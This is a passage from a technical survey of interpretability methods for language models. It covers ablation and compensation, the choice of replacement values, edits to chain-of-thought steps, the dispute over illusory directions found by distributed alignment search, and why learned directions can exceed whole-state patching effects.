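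They then varied the core's signal in steps, which they call doses and write as λ. At λ = +1 the core has its normal activation for the statement, at λ = −1 it has its activation for the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it has the midpoint of the two. For example, if a core neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, doses of +1, 0 and −1 for the true statement give activations of 3, 2 and 1.

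At each dose they measured what later neurons, and similar small parts of a layer, contribute to the right verdict. To do so they replaced the later neuron's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core's signal there weakened to the same degree, and recorded how far the model's preference for the right verdict fell. They found that the contribution approximately follows a straight line:

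E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core's signal, and γ is the amount each unit of the signal adds. Ahmad and colleagues call the neuron a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it opposes the signal.

The table compares a later neuron, with own = 0.5 and γ = −1, to a hypothetical backup that switches on when the dose falls below 0.25.

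| Dose λ | Counterweight, 0.5 − λ | Backup that switches on |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (original model) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| −1 (partner's signal) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher who compares only the original model with one in which the signal is gone sees the neuron go from −0.5 to 0.5 in both columns, as if the ablation had recruited it. But the counterweight always subtracts one logit per unit of the core's signal, so it subtracts nothing when the signal is gone. Only doses between and beyond these two distinguish it from a switch. With own = 1 and γ = −1, the contribution would be exactly 0 in the original model and 1 after the ablation, so a counterweight can even look like a completely idle backup.

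Of 81 directions (neurons and comparable units) that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. These results are hard to reconcile with an abrupt switch, but they don't establish that the response is a straight line, because a parabola or straight segments between neighbouring measurements predicted the new values better. Past λ = −1, the responses levelled off and the law no longer held.

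The slopes also have a basis in the weights. A direction whose input weights align closely with the core's output tends to have a larger slope, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports the view that the coupling exists before any ablation. In the neuron that Ahmad and colleagues highlight in Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted contribution goes from roughly −3 at λ = +1 to −0.6 at λ = −1. Within the range of natural activations, this neuron always hinders the verdict, but less so as λ decreases.

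### Do counterweights explain the backup heads?

Ahmad and colleagues also returned to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. They created pairs of sentences by swapping the two names, then varied the signal of two of the three name movers. Seven of the known circuit's ten heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes. One of the negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues had already found to oppose the answer, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. A backup head had the next steepest, at −0.13, and two other backup heads barely responded. The second negative name mover's response was curved, but it became linear when the researchers also controlled the first negative name mover.

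This is weaker evidence about the backup heads than the word "counterweight" suggests. A negative slope shows that a head gradually contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens, but a backup that compensated gradually would also have a negative slope. The third name mover also remained active, whereas Wang and colleagues had ablated all three.

The main experiment is also limited to one task with a single-token answer. Ahmad and colleagues selected only directions whose output weights strongly promote or suppress words such as "truth", "lie" or "wrong". A component that affects the verdict without strongly promoting or suppressing such words would not have been among the 81, so 68 out of 81 does not estimate the share of all compensating components that follow the law.

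Gong and colleagues argue that backups are dormant until an ablation activates them. They score each head by how much the effect of ablating it grows once the name movers are removed. This score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the original model. When they instead removed other trios of heads that damaged the output about as much, the score did no better than chance, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. With the name movers removed, holding the heads identified by the score at their original outputs greatly reduced the logit difference, which shows that these heads compensate for the loss. But growth in importance does not show that a head was idle before, since the counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −1 would grow in importance in the same way.

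In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much each source of compensation contributes on the same task. When they ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contribute most to retrieving the name, the rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits. Heads known to suppress the answer supplied 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, all other components together supplied 0.51, and normalization supplied the rest. The 0.51 may include reduced suppression by components outside the small group they had identified as suppressors, so it does not prove that dormant backups exist.

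They also held the responding heads at their original outputs, to see how much damage the ablation would have done without them. The results differ between a small and a large model:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed (logits) | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Fall in the logit difference, all components free to respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Fall with backup heads held | 0.08 | 0.88 |
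| Fall with backup and suppressing heads held | 0.73 | 1.02 |

In the small model, the logit difference rose slightly after the ablation, mostly because the suppressing heads suppressed less. In the large model, the other heads compensated much less, and holding the backup heads fixed had a larger effect than additionally holding the suppressing heads fixed. An ablation of the same size may therefore show most of a head's contribution in one model and none of it in another.

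### The replacement value changes the result

The dose axis also shows why zero, mean and resample ablation can give different results. If a core neuron again has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, the midpoint is 2 and one unit of dose is a change of 1 in activation. Setting the activation to zero gives the true statement a dose of −2, which is twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement's normal activation. It gives the false statement a dose of +2, which doubles the signal the ablation was meant to remove.

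Mean ablation puts the activation near the midpoint on average, but not for every pair. When a pair's two activations are close together, even a small distance from their midpoint is a large dose. For the two name movers that Ahmad and colleagues studied, the median dose under mean ablation was almost exactly 0, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of pairs with one name mover and 8% with the other. Under resample ablation, the dose depends on which other input supplies the value.

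The methods also differ in how much misleading information they insert, an effect that *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls spoofing. In the indirect-object task, a name mover's output from another sentence may indicate the wrong name, which is worse than indicating none. Optimal ablation inserts the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No replacement drawn independently of the input can do less damage on average, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from the constants it might insert, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it.

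For the median component of GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. So most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation is damage from the inserted zero. The methods also rank components differently. When researchers can construct a matched sentence with different names, the best comparison is often an ablation that swaps in the component's output on that sentence. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with that of optimal ablation and 0.59 with that of zero ablation.

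Optimal ablation does not remove the problem of compensation, because it chooses the constant based on the model's final output, after later components have responded. If some constant causes a backup to take over completely, optimal ablation will favour that constant, and the original component will appear unimportant. The result correctly measures how well the model can do without the component, but not how much the component contributes in the unedited model.

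The same choice affects whole circuits, since researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined the usual score:

faithfulness = (logit difference of the circuit ÷ logit difference of the full model) × 100%

They list six choices that affect such a score, including the replacement value, whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them, and which token positions to ablate. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. For the indirect-object circuit, resample ablation gave lower faithfulness than mean ablation, and some methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score can exceed 100% if, for example, the ablation disables components that make the right answer less likely.

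Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. When Wang and colleagues insert averages from sentences with the same template, those averages supply the grammar, and the circuit only has to find the right name. Under zero ablation, the circuit would have to supply the grammar as well. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* points out that setting even an irrelevant component to zero can also give later, relevant ones inputs outside their usual distribution. We therefore learn little about the original model from a statement such as "this circuit is 87% faithful" unless we also know which ablation was used.

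### Editing the steps of a chain of thought

A model can also compensate for an edit to the text it writes. Reasoning models write a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can test whether a model uses a step by changing that step and checking whether what follows changes accordingly. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, applied this test to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on 256 additions of three-digit numbers.

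For 111 + 435, the chain first adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, and then 5 to get 546. Kang and colleagues changed a digit in one of the steps, for example turning "511 + 30" into "611 + 30". A model that relies on the written numbers should then continue with 641. The tested model gave the answer that fitted the edit 39.3% of the time on average across five steps of the chain, and only 21.1% of the time for the step that adds the tens. On their face, these figures suggest that the model mostly ignores what it has written and works out the sum in some other way.

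Kang and colleagues also tested whether the edit itself had caused this. They recorded attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each head draws on each token, in 20 other additions with no edits and imposed them on the edited runs. The model now gave the answer that fitted the edit 73.3% of the time. With patterns from other edited runs, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention patterns was not enough to produce the increase. It appears that a wrong digit changes where the heads attend, and that the model then relies less on that digit than it would on a correct one.

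The effect of an edit also depended on the layer. When the researchers replaced the digit's state at a single layer between 5 and 19, the model's answer mostly matched the edit, but when they replaced it earlier or later, the model mostly gave its original answer. They suggest that an early edit leaves enough layers for the model to detect the inconsistency and adjust, while a late one comes after the answer has largely formed. When the model could continue writing after an edit, it explicitly corrected the error in about three quarters of 60 sampled chains.

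These results undermine the conclusion that the model ignores its written steps, but they don't show how much it relies on them in an ordinary run. They also come from combining attention patterns from correct sums with a wrong digit, which never happens without editing. In an unedited chain, the written number matches whatever the model may have computed internally, so we can't tell from the output alone which one it used.

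The addition task is also easy for the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered reasoning steps in three other models and found that the models relied on the steps more as tasks got harder, ignoring the altered steps on easy tasks and following them on hard ones. But this comparison may have the problem that Kang and colleagues describe. A model that finds a task easy is probably also better at detecting a wrong step, so its written reasoning could appear unused even if the model relies on it whenever the steps are correct.

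## The dispute over patching a single direction

Patching can make a component look important when the model doesn't use it, which is the opposite of the error that ablation can cause. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this can easily happen when researchers patch a single direction found by optimisation, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), and called the result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the team that developed DAS, replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these cases reflect ordinary facts about how networks represent information, and that the practical examples came from poor training and evaluation.

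### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues start from a network small enough to work out by hand. It multiplies a number x by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden activations, then combines them with the weights (0, 2, 1):

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The network outputs its input. The disconnected unit varies with the input but has an outgoing weight of 0. The dormant unit has an outgoing weight of 2 but is 0 for every input. The working unit copies the input to the output.

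Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the working unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as one would expect. Patching the disconnected unit changes nothing because its outgoing weight is 0, and patching the dormant unit only replaces 0 with 0. But patching along the sum of these two, the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, does change the output:

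1. The reading along v is 5/√2 for the source and 1/√2 for the base. The difference, 4/√2, comes entirely from the disconnected unit.
2. The patch adds this difference times v to the base state, which is (4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0).
3. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The output is the same as after patching the working unit, although the working unit still has its base value of 1. The disconnected unit supplied the information about the source input, and the patch used that information to activate a pathway through the dormant unit.

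For an exact match, the dormant unit needs an outgoing weight of 2, twice the working unit's, because the patch moves it by only half the difference between the inputs. Half is the most that such a patch can transfer. If v lies at an angle α to the disconnected unit's axis, the projection onto v changes by cos α times the difference between the inputs, and the dormant unit moves by sin α times that change. The product cos α sin α is largest at 45°, where it equals ½. A search for the direction with the largest effect should therefore tend towards equal parts of the two units' axes.

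### A test for the illusion

The MLP layers of a transformer have room for such directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a matrix of output weights, W_out, converts their activations into 768 numbers to add to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on the layer's output. Any direction v in the hidden activations splits into two perpendicular parts:

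v = v_used + v_ignored, where W_out v_ignored = 0

Makelov and colleagues test v by patching along each part of it separately, after rescaling that part to length one. Patching along the ignored part can't change the output. If patching along the used part has about the same effect as patching along v, the direction passes. If most of the effect disappears, the ignored part was supplying the information about the source input, and the used part was nearly dormant.

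Patching the whole layer also helps, because it gives the layer exactly the activations it has on the source input. The result therefore shows what the layer normally contributes when the input changes.

### An MLP layer in the indirect-object circuit

Makelov and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2 Small's circuit for identifying indirect objects. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and this signal steers the name movers away from that name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it.

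They used DAS to find a direction for name order in this MLP's hidden activations, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". A successful patch should make the model favour "John", the wrong answer. They measured

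reduction = 1 − (logit difference after the patch ÷ logit difference before it)

A reduction of 0% means the patch had no effect, and a reduction above 100% means the model favours the wrong name on average. A second measure was how often the patch flipped the prediction.

| What they patched | Reduction | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
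| Used part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Ignored part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Used part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Ignored part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Removing the ignored part of the direction eliminated most of its effect. The direction's two parts had similar lengths, 0.65 and 0.75, as expected from the argument about angles.

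The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. "Used" has a looser meaning here, because later components together depend on every dimension of the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues counted as used only the 192 dimensions that determine where the three name movers attend, so the "ignored" part could still have an effect. They also found that, in unedited runs, the four heads known to signal name order were the only components whose output along this direction depended on name order. This is good evidence that the original model uses the direction. However, patching the direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state, a pattern that researchers examined more closely in 2026.

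Two further experiments support the claim that the MLP direction is an artifact. Along the direction the name movers respond to, the MLP's output barely depended on name order in unedited runs but depended strongly on it after the patch. Makelov and colleagues also built an MLP with random weights and used DAS to find a direction in it. They patched that direction and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. The effect was even larger than with the trained weights, so the success of the patch can't depend on anything the real MLP learned.

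The problem also occurs with multidimensional subspaces. Patching a learned 100-dimensional subspace in the same MLP gave a reduction of 62%, but splitting each of its axes into a used and an ignored part and patching all the parts independently gave only 17%.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The layer receives the signal as part of its input, and its many hidden neurons usually preserve it, mostly in dimensions that don't affect the output of W_out. W_out can also write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one that carries the signal, even if the layer never does so on real text. DAS can therefore find such a direction by combining a hidden direction that preserves the signal with one that W_out maps to the signal's direction in the residual stream.

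### Locating facts and editing them

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect in factual recall. GPT-2 XL completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". For pairs of facts like this, they used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer along which patching from the Colosseum prompt makes the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. This often worked, but patching the whole layer, or only along the used part of the direction, barely changed the model's preference between the two answers.

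The conference version of the paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), reports that the experiment covered 40 pairs. The difference between the two prompts' activations aligned much more closely with the ignored part of the learned direction (cosine similarity of about 0.9) than with the used part (about 0.4).

These results may explain an earlier puzzle about where models store facts. One way to locate a fact is causal tracing. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, so that the model can no longer recall the fact, and then restores the original activations at one place to see how far the right answer recovers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give the example of the Space Needle, where the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 with noise.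 They express the recovery as a fraction:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) ÷ (p_normal − p_noised)

If restoring some activations raised the probability to 0.5, the tracing effect would be 0.499 ÷ 0.922, or about 0.54.

Hase and colleagues tested the expectation that a fact is easiest to change at the layers where its tracing effect is large. They edited 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes the output weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

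At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer left much more of the variance unexplained, but tracing still never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the total variance. Tracing was most informative when the goal was to make the model give the right answer to the noised prompt, which they attribute to the noise. Part of what tracing measures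 may therefore be specific to noised runs.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, and that an edit to one layer can override what others contribute. They conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism for this. ROME replaces W_out with W_out + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For hidden activations u, the edit adds (b·u)a to the layer's output. It is a rank-one edit because everything it adds is a multiple of the single vector a. Patching along v adds

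(v·(u_source − u_base)) W_out v

to the output. A rank-one edit adds exactly the same if a equals this vector and b·u_base = 1, so every such patch has an equivalent weight edit for that prompt. The weight edit applies to every token and not just the patched one, but in Makelov and colleagues' experiments this made a negligible difference to the answers.

They also did the reverse, approximating ROME's edits by changing activations along one direction. The approximation was close in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the ignored part of each direction, every score fell below 0.001.

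An illusory direction therefore provides a way to edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it. The ignored part of the activations identifies the subject, and a normally dormant part changes the answer. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but it makes a successful edit poor evidence that the layer stored the original fact. The equivalence shows that ROME can work this way, but not that this explains all of Hase and colleagues' results, most of which come from a different model.

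### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu and colleagues reran the indirect-object experiment and got nearly the same numbers. Patching the learned direction flipped the prediction 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP. They dispute the original interpretation of these results.

They argue that the test rejects good explanations too. In the three-unit network, both sides accept the working unit's axis, (0, 0, 1), as a correct answer. But the outgoing weights (0, 2, 1) also ignore any changes in the dormant and working units that cancel out, such as (0, −1, 2). The working unit's axis therefore has an ignored part as well:

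(0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.4, 0.2) + (0, −0.4, 0.8)

The first vector on the right is the part the model uses. When Wu and colleagues patch along it from 5 into 1, the output rises only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change from 1 to 5. By this calculation, even the direction that fully determines the output is an illusion.

The 20% figure comes from not rescaling the used part to length one. After rescaling, the same patch gives an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale, but they claim that this makes the illusion larger, which is incorrect for this patch. Even with rescaling, the test can't distinguish the two directions when there is only one output. The illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same used part after rescaling, so it passes too. The test could distinguish them if the next layer received the dormant and working units separately,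 because the used part of the illusory direction would then be the dormant unit alone. A real MLP layer, with hundreds of outputs, is more like this second case.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the states real inputs produce can vary in any direction, including directions that later weights ignore. In the three-unit network, all natural states lie on the line (x, 0, x). Patching along this line from 5 into 1 gives (5, 0, 5), exactly the state that the network computes for 5, yet the ignored part accounts for 90% of the direction's squared length. A large ignored part is therefore not a sign of an artifact. But a direction v with a large ignored part can still pass the rescaled test, because if two states differ only along v, patching along the used part changes the layer's output exactly as much as patching along v. A direction fails when its used part varies too little between the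 inputs to account for the effect.

Another objection is that a network can have more than one correct description. The three-unit network computes x, but it can also be described as computing x − x + x. The reading along (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes x to the output, the reading along (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −x, and the working unit contributes x. Patching the first contribution from 1 to 5 gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this description, the patch replaced a real copy of the input. Wu and colleagues would therefore regard a well-supported case in a language model as a discovery about the model's causal structure.

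Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the illusory direction looks like the working one with different axes. They think hidden cancellation is unlikely in real models, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer. The experiment with random weights also suggests that the direction exists because of the layer's position in the network, regardless of what the layer has learned. A change of axes that made the MLP direction look natural would have to mix the activations of attention heads with those of MLP layers, which seem to do different jobs. These are good reasons to prefer their description, but they depend on heads and MLP layers being the right units for an explanation.

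### Training and evaluation

Wu and colleagues' first practical objection is to the choice of measure. They judge an explanation by its interchange intervention accuracy. The MLP direction scores only 4.2%, so a researcher using this measure would never have claimed to find name order there. In an earlier study of the model Alpaca, they had found accuracies of around 85%. They also warn that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when nothing important has changed. If a patch lowers the probability a model gives the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by about 50%.

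That example doesn't resemble the indirect-object task, where the average logit difference is about 3.3. Reducing it by 46.7% lowers the odds in favour of the right name from 27:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues also say that several heads jointly signal name order, so one shouldn't expect patching a single component to flip the answer. Wu and colleagues' own results support this. Using DAS on individual heads in layer 8 gave 0% accuracy for every head, including the two that Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the signal. Low accuracy therefore doesn't show that a component plays no part.

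Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual-recall experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair, so DAS only had to find a direction that made the model output "Rome". At best, such a direction matches an algorithm that always returns the source prompt's answer, which doesn't explain how the model recalls facts. Wu and colleagues would train on many facts and test on others. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, which says that the illusion seems to be strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

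Overfitting is a less likely explanation for the indirect-object result, because Makelov and colleagues tested that direction on names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not in its training data. The large drop after removing the ignored part therefore still needs an explanation.

### What would settle the dispute

Wu and colleagues treat high accuracy on examples that DAS has not seen as the main evidence for an explanation. If several explanations pass this test, researchers can try to match more of each algorithm's variables to parts of the network. Wu and colleagues still expect that complex models will often have several fully correct explanations.

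However accurately patching a direction changes the output, Makelov and colleagues also want evidence that the direction carries the property in ordinary runs, that the part of it that the model uses accounts for the effect, and that the components known to compute the property write to it. They recommend searching in the residual stream because every earlier component's contribution at a token passes through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP layer.

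Both sides agree that the MLP in layer 8 is not where GPT-2 Small computes the order of the names. They would still disagree about a direction that had high accuracy on new examples but failed the test. Makelov and colleagues would say that patching it shows what the model can do when edited, not how it normally produces its answer. Wu and colleagues would say that patching it reveals a real part of the model's causal structure, even if another part normally cancels its effect. Further patching may not resolve this, because "inactive" and "active but cancelled" can be two descriptions of the same weights.

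## Learned directions that change the output more than the whole state does

Makelov and colleagues accepted that the original GPT-2 Small uses the direction they found in its residual stream. Patching that direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while patching the whole state, which contains the direction, lowered it by 123.6%. Other researchers have reported the same pattern, often with a larger gap. If a larger effect were better evidence that a direction carries a concept, these results would imply that part of the state carries more of the concept than the whole state does.

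### How DAS learns a subspace

DAS needs a proposed algorithm, a layer of the network, and a number of dimensions, k, for the variable it will look for. It never changes the network's weights. It trains an orthogonal matrix, which describes the state with a new set of perpendicular axes, and k of these axes form the columns of P in the patching formula. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out the training, which repeats four steps:

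1. Take a base input and a source input.
2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give the variable the value it has on the source input. Call the resulting answer y.
3. Run the network on the base input and patch the k axes from the source run.
4. Adjust the axes by gradient descent so that the patched network gives y a higher probability.

Training minimises the cross-entropy, the sum of −log p(y) over all such pairs. Cross-entropy reaches zero only if the patched network gives y a probability of 1, so training keeps favouring directions with a larger effect even when y is already the most likely answer. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out pairs.

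Whole-state patching copies the entire state from the same place in the source run, so it transfers only what the network computed there on a real input. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses it as the reference for every learned direction because it involves no training. Tigges and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction for sentiment in the language model Pythia-1.4b. The direction scored 109.8% on a scale where patching a whole layer scores exactly 100%. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS's median score was 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size.

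### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state. Let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the rate at which the output changes as the state moves along each axis. The output here is the logit for the source input's answer minus the logit for the base input's answer. To first order, meaning for changes small enough that the output responds in a straight line, adding a vector v to the state changes the output by w·v. Patching the whole state therefore has the effect w·Δ. Patching along a direction d of length one adds (d·Δ)d, which has the effect

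(w·d)(d·Δ)

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that over any complete set of perpendicular directions, the effects of the individual directions add up to w·Δ, the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions together change the output the opposite way.

Suppose the gradient is (2, −1) and the state change is (1, 1).

| What the patch copies | Change to the state | Effect on the output |
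|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| First axis | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Second axis | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Best single direction, (0.99, 0.16) | (1.13, 0.18) | 2.08 |
| Direction perpendicular to the best | (−0.13, 0.82) | −1.08 |

The first axis has twice the effect of the whole state because the patch leaves out the second axis, which lowers the output by 1. In an unedited run on the source input, both changes occur together and the output rises by only 1. The best direction does slightly better still. It lies halfway between w and Δ, and patching along it moves the state by 1.13 along the first axis, further than the source input itself does. Its effect is

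½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|) = ½(1 + √10) ≈ 2.08

If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the best direction changes the output ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times as much as the whole state does. The two effects are equal only if w and Δ point the same way. As θ approaches 90°, the effect of the whole state shrinks to zero but the effect of the best direction does not, which is how the dormant-unit illusion arises.

With many pairs of inputs, the network and the inputs determine the range of average effects a single direction can have, and the training objective determines where DAS ends up in that range. The range can be wide. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured θ at the last state before the output on tasks with two possible answers and found a median of 79.7°. By the formula, the best direction at that angle has about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

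Such a result may instead mean that the learned direction isolates the concept, if the second axis carries an unrelated variable that happens to oppose the first. In CausalGym's pairs for verb agreement, such as "senators" and "minister", both the number and the noun change. Tanyel and Ayvaz made new pairs that change only the number. DAS's median effect was still 1.20 to 2.14 times that of the whole state, depending on the model, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 times on the original pairs. The choice of noun therefore doesn't explain the excess, although some other feature of plural nouns still could.

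### Changing only the training objective

If the excess comes from the objective, a different objective should remove it. Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this at the last state, in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Everything that affects the next token passes through this state, so patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. They call this the total effect.

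DAS trained with cross-entropy clearly exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. Training DAS from the same starting directions with a squared error that penalises departures from the total effect in either direction reduced the median departure to 3.0%. A third objective, which compares the patched model's whole next-token distribution with that of the source run, gave medians between 0.91 and 1.06 times the total effect.

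The same explanation fits most of the cases in which the learned direction did not change the output more than the whole state did. These cases come from sentences where the base input's answer is "ever", a word to which the models assigned a very low probability. Lowering an unlikely word's logit barely reduces the cross-entropy, even though it raises the logit difference as much as lowering a likely word's logit would. Training therefore did little to push the direction toward the largest possible effect.

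Wu and colleagues wanted high accuracy on examples that DAS was not trained on, but such accuracy does not rule out an excess. On new prompts from RAVEL, a benchmark about facts such as a city's language, DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could. However, the excess often disappeared when the test sentences were constructed differently from the training sentences. Accuracy can also miss an excess because it depends only on which answer the model produces. In 317 of the 1,103 cases, DAS and whole-state patching both produced the source's answer on every test pair.

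Before the last layer, a single state carries only some of the information that reaches the output, and patching the whole state usually has less than the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared whole-state patching with DAS in the six smallest models, at 18,221 sites, each a position in a sentence at one layer. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 of the 18,221 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with a second position. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

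Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. How strongly a later head attends to a position depends partly on the state there. A learned direction can therefore make the last position attend to a site more than it would after whole-state patching, which gives the site influence it normally lacks. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention patterns at their values from the base run, 58% of the excess disappeared, but whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

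The training objective mattered here too. Directions trained with a squared error to match the total effect exceeded whole-state patching by about as much as those trained with cross-entropy. Directions trained with the same error to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same site came close to that effect. Untrained directions can also exceed whole-state patching. In a comparison that summed effects over all sites and left out the indirect-object task, patching along the average state change had 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching, patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times, and patching along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times.

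The result shows that the size of a learned effect is largely the researcher's choice, since a loss with a target should produce effects near that target. It does not show that minimizing the squared error finds a better direction, because many directions can have the same effect as the whole state, and only some of them may carry the concept.

### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction should do three things:

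1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, either alone or as an addition to patching one other position in the layer, whichever gives the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the learned direction has an effect but the reference is not clearly above zero, do not take the effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

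They also advise repeating the patch with attention held fixed. The table shows the results of the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B with the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source inputs have the opposite sentiment. All effects are given as multiples of the total effect and averaged over 100 pairs.

| Site | Whole state | DAS direction | DAS direction, attention held |
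|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| second "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last state | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

"Cherished" at layer 10 appears more important than "sweet" at layer 8 under DAS, but less important under whole-state patching. The apparent importance of "cherished" almost vanishes when attention is held fixed. Holding attention fixed makes no difference at the last state because no attention layer follows it.

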